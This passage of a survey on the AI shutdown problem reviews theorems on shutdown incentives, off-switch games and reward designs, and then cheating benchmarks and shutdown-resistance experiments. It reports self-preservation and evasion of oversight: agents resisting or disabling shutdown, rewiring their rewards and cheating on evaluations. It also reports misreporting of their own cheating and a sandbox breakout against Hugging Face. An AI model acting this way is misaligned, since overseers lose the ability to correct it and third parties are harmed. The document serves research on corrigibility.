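| C: cautious, prepares for shutdown | 0.0 | 1.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| D: cautious, prepares to carry on | 0.9 | −0.1 | 10% | 0.8 |

The condition on bets requires the assistant to prefer B to A and D to C. Weak indifference requires it to prefer C to B and A to D. Its preferences are therefore circular, since it prefers A to D, D to C, C to B and B to A. No agent can satisfy both conditions in every situation without such circular preferences.

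A utility-indifferent agent accepts unreasonable bets. If it wants paperclips, it would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the shutdown button and destroys a million if somebody does, even when a press is very likely. The proof does not rule out an agent that violates one of the conditions in a limited and harmless way.

### When does an agent manipulate its button?

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a more general result that does not assume a utility function. The agent has three options: Leave the button alone, Prevent a press or Cause one. Prevent lowers the chance of a press and Cause raises it, and the options have no other effect on what follows. A lottery is a set of possible futures with a probability for each. The theorem has six conditions:

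- The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which others are available.
- It predicts what it would do at the next step and uses this to evaluate its present options.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- It is indifferent to shifts of probability between lotteries it likes equally.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, and *Y* at least as much as *Z*, it likes *X* at least as much as *Z*.
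- It prefers *X* to *Y* exactly when it prefers a higher chance of *X*, with *Y* as the alternative, to a lower one.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, and will reliably choose Cause if it has the opposite preference. Suppose the agent prefers no press, and the chance of a press is 50% under Leave and 10% under Prevent. Choosing Prevent then raises the chance of its preferred outcome from 50% to 90%, and by the last condition it wants the higher chance.

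The theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference either way, but Thornley argues that useful agents will usually have one. Consider an agent that discovers facts, always prefers more facts to fewer in lives of equal length, and can compare any two lotteries. If a short life and a long life can each yield from 0 to 5 facts, there are 36 ways to pair them, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6. A third theorem shows that even a minimally patient agent will sometimes give up some progress toward its goal now to influence whether the button is pressed later.

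These impossibility results concern incentives, not computability. The argument about bets uses four plans with known probabilities, and Thornley's theorem describes an agent whose preferences are already settled. Both would hold even for an agent with a halting oracle. If a designer found preferences that avoid both problems, there would still be no program that could certify arbitrary agents.

### What does the operator have to know?

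*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the agent a reason to seek the operator's decision. In the game, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what that utility is. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the assistant believes a clean-up script has an 80% chance of gaining the company 10 points and a 20% chance of losing it 20. Running the script at once is worth $0.8\times10-0.2\times20=4$ points on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the operator always decides correctly, waiting for the operator's decision is worth $0.8\times10=8$, because the operator stops the script whenever it would do harm. The assistant therefore expects to gain 4 points by leaving the off switch working.

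If the operator makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the script is good or bad, waiting is worth

$$0.8\times10(1-e)-0.2\times20e=8-12e.$$

This is less than 4 when the operator is wrong more than a third of the time, and the assistant then does better to bypass the operator. If the assistant is certain that the script is worth 10 points, any chance of a mistaken press makes bypassing the operator the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch. They also warn against making the agent as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

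To always decide correctly, an operator must know whether the script will do more good than harm, which requires knowing whether it will eventually delete the backups. The game assumes that the operator knows this. By the Church–Turing thesis, an operator who follows a fixed method cannot answer the question for every script, because no program can. People do have information that the classifier lacks, such as whether losing data for thirty hours counts as destroying it. They can also investigate one script closely if they have time, but at PocketOS the whole deletion took nine seconds. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that people may be unable to process data fast enough to decide well, as in stock trading that takes milliseconds.

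The operator may also lack information that the agent has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has obtained some code for deleting files. The code suits either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. Only the user knows which version is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs if the code runs:

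| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of $(-1+5)/4=1$. The pair does better if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, for an average of $(3-1+5)/4=7/4$. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore acts without asking a perfectly rational user half the time. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the user more information makes the agent defer less. An agent can always defer without loss if the user has all the agent's information, but a company may want an assistant because nobody there has time to read all the company's scripts.

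### What if the agent's idea of the reward is wrong?

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is well founded. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which it is not. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which an agent learns a person's values while acting on them. In the example, a safe option is worth 1 point, and a risky one is equally likely to gain 2 points or lose 50. The person knows which it will do. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, so the agent values the risky option at 2 or 54 points and always takes it. It therefore loses 50 points in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points. No outcome is worth more than 2 points, so the person expects a loss overall.

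Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty agent expects to gain by ignoring it. If the programmers hard-code the agent to obey, the person can order the safe option and shut down any agent that takes the risky one. The average result is then $0.9\times1+0.1\times0=0.9$.

The hard-coded version returns to the simple condition "somebody has pressed the button". Carey favours it because it relies on one small verified module being correct, whereas the off-switch game relies on the agent's whole model of human values. However, it fails if the faulty agent can avoid the situations in which the button works. Arbital points out that an agent that can rewrite its own code may also remove the module if shutdown would interfere with its goal.

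Other writers doubt that uncertainty is enough, even without a programming error. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts the off-switch result but says that it weakens if the person is irrational or the agent overconfident. A company presses the button mostly when something has gone wrong, and the problem may be that the agent is overconfident.

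### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt set out what the agent and the person must each do for shutdown to protect the person. Let $U$ be the person's utility under the agent's actual behaviour and $U_{\text{off}}$ their utility if the agent shuts down, with 0 as a neutral level. They define three conditions:

- Obedience: the agent, together with any agents it has created, shuts down whenever the person requests it.
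- Vigilance: the person requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, $U$ has a lower expected value than $U_{\text{off}}$.
- Caution: $\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{off}}]\ge 0$, so shutting the agent down does no harm on average.

Caution excludes an agent that makes itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant person would never dare to switch it off.

If all three hold, the person requests shutdown whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and the agent obeys. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The person's expected utility is therefore at least 0, since $\mathbb{E}[U]\ge\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{off}}]\ge0$. Suppose that continuing gains 5 points in 90% of situations and loses 100 in the rest, and that stopping is worth 0. The agent averages −5.5 points if left alone and 4.5 if a fully informed and vigilant person oversees it.

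An operator can be vigilant without solving the halting problem, because vigilance allows unnecessary requests. An operator who always presses the button is vigilant, although the average is then 0. One who presses it for every script they cannot vouch for may do much better. An operator who knows more about what the agent is going to do can remain vigilant with fewer presses.

The definitions of vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who knew this function could simply build an agent to maximise it, and would need a shutdown button much less. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the operator. Nayebi also has to assume a vigilant overseer to prove that his corrigible agent benefits people, since a perfectly corrigible agent can still do harm if nobody stops it.

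Constant supervision is often impractical, so Carey and Everitt also define shutdown alignment, which requires an agent to shut down whenever continuing would be worse for the person, whether or not anybody asks it to. The agent then has to judge for itself whether continuing would be worse, which is the classifier's original task.

### Do specified circumstances bring the classifier back?

David Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* requires obedience only in specified circumstances *C*. In those circumstances, the agent must shut down when somebody requests it and must not try to prevent such requests. Otherwise, it should pursue its goals competently. Thorstad is examining arguments that AI threatens human survival, so his *C* covers cases where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He drops the rule against causing shutdown requests because an agent about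 to cause a catastrophe might do well to encourage someone to request its shutdown.

Predicting whether an agent's actions would lead to catastrophe is the kind of problem that Alfonseca and colleagues proved undecidable. If the agent had to establish that it was in *C* before obeying, it would need the classifier again, and a mistake could make it refuse a request that mattered. But the agent can meet the requirement by obeying every request, without knowing what *C* is. *C* then only describes which refusals would be disastrous, which is how Thorstad uses it.

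An agent that obeys everyone will also stop when it should not, as the car with the toddler would. A designer can limit this by specifying who may ask it to stop. A program can check whether a request carries an administrator's password because that depends only on the record, unlike whether continuing would be disastrous.

Thorstad also argues that a request to stop changes the incentives in Thornley's theorem. His dog would rather eat something foul than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, so the agent may then expect a worse outcome from continuing. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also object to evading a request, whereas the theorem assumes that the agent does not care about manipulation in itself.

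This reply works for an agent that understands requests and gives them enough weight. Carey's faulty agent does not, and Thornley doubts that training could make developers confident that an agent's aversion to manipulation is general and strong enough. Thorstad answers that an agent that does not always do what people want can still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe. Neither the theorem nor Thorstad's reply can establish how often trained agents will heed such a warning.

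## Does a computable shutdown reward produce an agent that shuts down?

A company can reward its server assistant for stopping when an administrator sends a password, or when a step counter reaches its limit. A short program can check either condition, so the halting problem does not affect the reward. The assistant may still keep running, because training may fail to find a policy that earns the reward, or may produce one that exploits mistakes in the reward.

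*Reward Fuse*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, proposes changing the reward function once a tripwire detects a dangerous state, so that shutting down earns more than anything else. It deliberately does not specify how the tripwire detects danger, which is the shutdown classifier's job. The proposal also brings back the problem of how much to reward shutdown, because an agent that foresees a large reward has a reason to set off the tripwire.

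### Finding and learning the best policy

An agent usually observes only part of its environment. The server assistant, for example, sees what its commands print but not what is happening on the cloud provider's machines. The standard model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent's observations give it incomplete information about a hidden state. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can decide, for every finite POMDP, whether some policy reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold when the number of steps is unlimited.

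The undecidability comes from the halting problem. The agent's actions spell out what is supposed to be a complete record of a program *T* running until it halts. The environment has too little memory to store the record, but it can apply random tests as the symbols arrive. If *T* halts, the agent can spell out the true record repeatedly and pass with a probability close to 1. If *T* never halts, every such record contains an error, and no policy has more than a small chance of passing. The agent earns one point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so the reward is trivial to compute.

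A discount factor below 1 makes the problem easier, because a program can plan a limited number of steps ahead and find a policy within any chosen margin of optimal. But a nearly optimal policy may still ignore a shutdown reward that is far in the future.

Learning by trial and error has a further limit. Designers would like to calculate in advance how many steps an agent needs to guarantee that its learned policy is probably close to the best one. Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved in 2021 that, for agents learning to satisfy conditions written in linear temporal logic, this is possible only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the condition is met.

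An assistant can't be sure of learning by trial and error how to satisfy the condition "never delete the backups." Suppose one clean-up command is harmless and another has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting the backups on each use. If the assistant keeps using the second command forever, it is certain to delete them eventually. Yet 10,000 trials will show no deletion 99% of the time, so the assistant will probably be unable to tell the commands apart. More trials would expose this command but could miss one with a smaller risk, and nobody knows in advance how small the risk might be. A run-time monitor can still block the deletion because it doesn't have to learn which command is safe.

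### Does a single reward always fail?

Nayebi argues that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment. The argument, Proposition 1, adds three things to a POMDP:

- An "off" action, after which the agent receives 0 forever.
- A "rewire" action, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward.
- Some catastrophic states that people want to avoid but that the reward function scores as positive.

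Suppose the server assistant earns at most 1 point per step, rewiring gives it 3 points per step, and $\gamma=0.9$. Working forever is worth up to 10 points, switching off is worth 0, and rewiring is worth up to 30. The assistant therefore rewires itself if it can, and otherwise keeps working. It also goes through a catastrophic state if that is the only way to reach a valuable resource.

The proposition is weaker than it sounds. It fixes the reward for being off at 0, so it does not cover cases where the designer rewards shutdown after a request. The proof also involves no request to shut down, so an agent that stays on is not disobeying one.

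The rewiring argument also assumes that the agent values a future by the rewards it will receive in that future. An agent could instead judge every future by its present reward function. If that function rewards finished jobs, the assistant would leave it unchanged, because it would see that its rewired successor had no reason to finish any. But the same reasoning gives the assistant a motive to stop people from changing its reward function. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) points out that almost any goal creates this motive.

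Nayebi's remedy combines several rewards in a weighted sum, which is again a single number. An agent that counted rewired rewards would still gain from rewiring under this sum if the constant were large enough. It matters more whether the reward depends on the request. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that a robot cannot be both useful and willing to shut down if its utility is the value of the task plus a fixed value for being on or off. The value for being on or off has to change when a person says "shut down".

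Benavoli and colleagues also give the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so no amount of success at the task can make up for evading it. This priority is fragile if the agent has to estimate how well it is obeying. An assistant that estimated a 99.99997% chance of a working off switch under one plan and a 99.99996% chance under another would always choose the first plan, even if that plan accomplished nothing.

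### Five ranked rewards

Nayebi approximates such a ranking with large gaps between the weights. In each round, the agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person's approval. It receives five rewards:

| Rank | What the reward measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the agent waits for approval | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off |
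| 2 | Change in the predicted chance that the off switch works | −1 to 0 |
| 3 | Whether all its messages are true | +1 or −1 |
| 4 | Change in a set of other measures, such as the power supply | −1 to 0 |
| 5 | Success at the task | $-B$ to $B$ |

Suppose $B=1$ and every action has either the full impact on the fourth measure or none. The weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. An assistant that acts without approval but is otherwise perfect scores $-7+4+1=-2$. An assistant that waits for approval but lies, has the full impact and fails at its task scores $7-4-3-1=-1$, which is higher, so the best policy always waits for approval.

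Smaller impacts require larger gaps between the weights. If the smallest possible impact is 0.01 instead of 1, the fourth weight has to be more than 200 times the fifth, or the assistant might cause a small side effect to do its task better.

This agent never shuts down on its own initiative, because the first reward penalises that as heavily as acting without approval. It leaves the shutdown condition, and the difficulty of judging scripts, to the person who approves its actions.

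### What do the error bounds guarantee?

Developers would have to train a model to estimate these rewards, and the agent's planning would be imperfect too. Nayebi's Theorem 3 limits the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step in $T$ rounds:

$$\Pr(\text{failure})\le \varepsilon_\gamma\,C_\Delta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t},\qquad \varepsilon_\gamma=\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+\frac{4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

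Here $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the estimated reward, $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is the return lost through imperfect planning, and $C_\Delta$ is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. For ten rounds at $\gamma=0.3$, the sum is

$$1+\frac{1}{0.3}+\cdots+\frac{1}{0.3^9}\approx 72{,}600.$$

To keep the chance of failure below 1%, the product $\varepsilon_\gamma C_\Delta$ would have to be less than about 1.4 in ten million.

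Moreover, the theorem does not apply at $\gamma=0.3$. It requires each safety margin to be larger than $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights plus $B$ times the fifth. This stops rewards in later rounds from outweighing a violation now. The margin for the fourth reward is less than the fourth weight, $\alpha_4$. But the first three weights are all larger than $\alpha_4$, so $B_{\max}$ is more than $4\alpha_4$. The condition therefore requires

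$$\alpha_4>\frac{8\alpha_4\gamma}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{so}\quad \gamma<\tfrac19.$$

With the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, $\gamma$ has to be below 1/41. Nayebi puts the limit at 1/3 because the calculation raises the fourth weight but not the first three. At any $\gamma$ below 1/9, the sum for ten rounds is more than 435 million.

For higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, which means limiting them to a fixed range. Clipping cannot satisfy the condition when $\gamma$ is 1/2 or more. If the range is $-b$ to $b$, the margin is at most $2b$, but it must be larger than $2b\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is at least $2b$ for these values of $\gamma$.

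Two further guarantees in the theorem rule out little or nothing. One concerns a measure of lost human control that runs from 0 to 1. If the agent avoids all the listed failures for ten rounds, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of this measure exceeding 0.9 is at most $e^{-0.9^2/20}$, or about 96%.

The other promises that the agent benefits people on balance if

$$F\le\frac{(g-B)D}{(g-B)D+2B/(1-\gamma)}.$$

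Here $F$ is the upper bound on the chance of failure given above, which is proportional to the error $\varepsilon_\gamma$. $D$ is the sum of $\gamma^t$ over the $T$ rounds, and $g$ is the lowest expected task reward when no failure occurs. No task reward exceeds $B$, so $g-B$ is never positive, while the denominator is always positive. The error would therefore have to be negative if $g<B$ and zero if $g=B$. Nayebi describes the bound as non-vacuous when $g\ge B$, but it then applies only to an agent that makes no errors and always earns the highest possible task reward.

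This second guarantee fails because the proof allows shutdown to be worth as much as $B$ in every round. The designer can repair it by fixing the value of shutdown at 0. The agent then benefits people on balance whenever the chance of failure is at most $g/(g+B)$, which is one third when $g=B/2$. This repair does not remove the huge multiplier in the failure bound.

The theorem also requires the error in each learned reward to be small on every possible history, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. Nayebi's abstract describes learning each reward to a small mean-squared error, which is an average. A model can be accurate on average but badly wrong about a few histories, and an agent trained to maximise the model's estimates has an incentive to find them.

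### Optimisation finds a classifier's mistakes

Suppose that one script in 10,000 would delete the backups but gets past the classifier. An assistant that picked a script at random would almost never run one of these. If it generates 50,000 scripts and runs the one with the highest reward, there is a 99.3% chance that the candidates include at least one such script. Deleting the backups may also be the quickest way to free disk space, in which case the harmful script gets the highest reward. The low error rates that Pérez-Acle measured on random programs therefore do not apply to programs that an agent selects for their reward.

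Developers call this reward hacking. Hudson cites an example from April 2025, when OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4o had become too sycophantic. Rewarding answers that users approve of can favour flattery.

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan began publishing how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and gives Google's Gemini 4 Neon a rate of 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

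Cheating also happens outside such test scenarios. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models for cheating and found it in every one. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates between 9.1% and 14.1% for four of the models, across 475 cybersecurity runs each. Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check, because AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

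Rules against known tricks can push agents towards others. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs without a warning and in 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Four models cheated more when warned. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure.

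These tests measure how finished models treat a task's rules, not how models learn to exploit a shutdown classifier during training. They show that agents find shortcuts their designers did not intend, and that some models do this more than others. AISI attributes much of the difference to training methods, not just capability, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A company could reduce the risk by choosing a model that rarely cheats, but it would still do better with a reward that has no harm classifier to fool.

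### Can an agent be indifferent to how long it runs?

One computable shutdown reward depends only on the length of a run, which a program can read from the record. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) want an agent to have preferences between runs of the same length but not between runs of different lengths. They say an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

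They place an agent in a grid with coins to collect and a button that delays the end of the run. The agent plays a series of runs in the same grid. In run number $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m},$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $N$ is the number of earlier runs of the same length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, and $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length.

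Suppose runs can be either short or long, $\lambda=0.5$, and the first two runs were long. In the third run, the factor in front of $c/m$ is $0.5^{2-1}=0.5$ for another long run and $0.5^{0-1}=2$ for a short one, so a short run earns four times the reward for the same $c/m$. The agent cannot tell which run of the series it is in, so it cannot alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as many coins as it can in the time available. Dividing by $m$ keeps long runs from earning more just because they contain more coins.

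Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for this reward behaves this way. They trained simple agents in nine grids, and the agents learned to collect coins well and to vary the length of their runs. Training took only slightly longer than with an ordinary reward.

An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley and colleagues reply that in the real world each action could lead to many trajectory lengths, with different probabilities. Under further assumptions about advanced agents, an agent without preferences between lengths would never sacrifice anything to change those probabilities, and resisting shutdown usually requires some sacrifice. The agents in the grids choose a length directly, so the experiment does not test this step of the argument.

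The design may also make agents less useful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a grid in which a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more steps. A standard agent presses it and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. Thornley and colleagues' measure of usefulness does not capture this loss because it compares an agent only with the best result for a run of the same length. Hudson adds that an agent that reasons as if it could not affect its own running time may give too much weight to very unlikely events.

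### What if the reward sets a deadline?

Checking a deadline also requires only a clock. Melo and colleagues propose a penalty for running past the deadline that is larger than any reward the agent could earn. With at most 1 point per step and $\gamma=0.99$, working forever after the deadline is worth at most 100 points, so a penalty of 101 makes it best to stop. Discounting does not reduce the penalty at the deadline because the agent would incur it immediately.

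Discounting weakens the penalty earlier on. At the first step of a 1,000-step job, a penalty of 101 points at the deadline counts for about 0.004 points. The assistant would therefore accept 0.01 points for an action that prevented it from stopping on time, such as handing the job to a helper that nobody can switch off. Melo and colleagues also suggest changing the rewards and penalties gradually, but distant penalties would still count for little.

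A deadline limits how long an agent can do damage, but it doesn't restrict what the agent does before then, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Thornley and colleagues doubt that any time limit is both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's corrigibility transformation changes the reward so that the agent has nothing to gain by avoiding shutdown. Each action includes a choice to accept or reject shutdown commands and other updates, which the agent can reject without penalty. The reward for an action is the long-run value the agent would expect under its original goal if it rejected all updates, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it actually accepts them. The agent maximises only this immediate reward.

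Suppose the assistant's job is worth 10 points, unplugging the off switch costs 1, and the operator is going to order it to stop. With $\delta=0.5$, its options are worth:

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do the job and reject the order | 10 | 10 |
| Do the job and accept the order | 0 | 10.5 |
| Unplug the switch, then reject orders | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, then accept orders | 9 | 9.5 |

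Under the transformed reward, the assistant does its job, leaves the switch alone and stops when ordered. Hudson proves that the transformation makes any goal corrigible, as long as the goal doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself. If the environment meets a further condition, the agent also performs as well as before until an update arrives. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it cannot raise that reward by altering its goal or beliefs.

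The program that computes the reward has to check whether the agent accepted an update from the proper channel, but not whether a script is harmful. It also has to predict the long-run value of each action, which no program can do exactly for arbitrary scripts. An estimate is enough to make accepting better than rejecting, because the same estimate applies to both. But if the estimate for unplugging the switch were more than 1 point too high, the assistant would unplug it. Hudson acknowledges that the transformation gives no reason to leave the switch alone if unplugging it loses no points.

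Hudson extends the method to agents that create other agents by penalising every action that creates an incorrigible one. The proof assumes a known list of such actions. For an assistant that can write arbitrary programs, no procedure can recognise every obedient helper, so the company would have to ban some harmless helpers too.

### Rewarding shutdown is not the same as teaching it

Hudson tested the transformation on a grid in which an agent earns 32 points for reaching a goal. On the way, it crosses a tile that sends a legitimate shutdown command 90% of the time. The agent can obey the command, reject it, or press a button beforehand that disables the tile. Some versions of the grid also have a tile that sends illegitimate commands. The table shows the results of 64 training runs per design with only the legitimate tile active.

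| Design | Accepted shutdown | Disabled the tile |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 7.8% | 0% |
| 128 extra points for shutting down | 9.4% | 0% |
| Agent unable to reject commands | 1.6% | 79.7% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 92.2% | 0% |

The second row is the most direct evidence on computable rewards. The reward for shutting down was four times the reward for reaching the goal, and a program could easily compute it, yet the agents almost never shut down. This is probably because they practised only actions that rejected shutdown during early training. In Hudson's second experiment, agents collected fruit and could accept or reject updates to their goal. Early training favoured neither choice, and a large reward led agents to accept 96.4% of updates in the grids with the most fruit, compared with 97.7% under the transformation.

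Agents that could not reject a command mostly learned to disable its source. This supports the worry that a hard-coded agent will avoid situations where its shutdown button works. The transformation did much better, but Hudson has tested it only in small grids, not on language models.

Whether an agent shuts down also depends on its learning algorithm. Thornley and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Jan Leike and others trained two algorithms in a grid where a shutdown could interrupt the agent. Rainbow allowed the interruption, while A2C learned to avoid it.

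Even an agent that behaves perfectly in training may have learned a different goal from the one intended. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, 2023) considers an agent that has learned a reward function consistent with its training and now faces a new situation in which it can shut down. If that function favours shutdown, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting gives a function that favours staying on, provided the agent cares enough about the future. The new function fits the training equally well, because training never covered these states. With nine states to revisit, each function that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that do not. If all these functions are equally likely, the agent has at most a 10% chance of favouring shutdown.

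*Revisiting the shutdown problem* rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. Likewise, an agent that has obeyed many requests to stop may well obey an unfamiliar one. This objection is convincing for situations that resemble the training, and it gives developers a reason to include many shutdown requests in that training.

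### Do language models stop when told to?

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Each model ran a command to fetch the next problem. Partway through, a message warned the model that the next use of the command would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

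A request to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Benavoli and colleagues note that most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which developers usually intend to take precedence, than when it was in the user's message.

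Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* then examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same environment and concluded that the model resisted because it wrongly took finishing the problems to be its main goal. Resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown came first. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that three models also stopped resisting when the prompt explained that a more capable system was going to replace them. A model trying to preserve itself would have had more reason to resist in that case.

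Clearer instructions may not be enough in every setting, since no model obeyed every stop request in the coding tests by Biyani and colleagues.

These results suggest that training can make finishing a task a stronger habit than stopping. They do not show how any particular reward caused this, because the experimenters tested already trained models and did not vary the training. The experiments also did not test computability. The warning in Schlatter and colleagues' experiment was a line of text that a program could have detected with a simple search, and the models that resisted had all the information they needed to stop.
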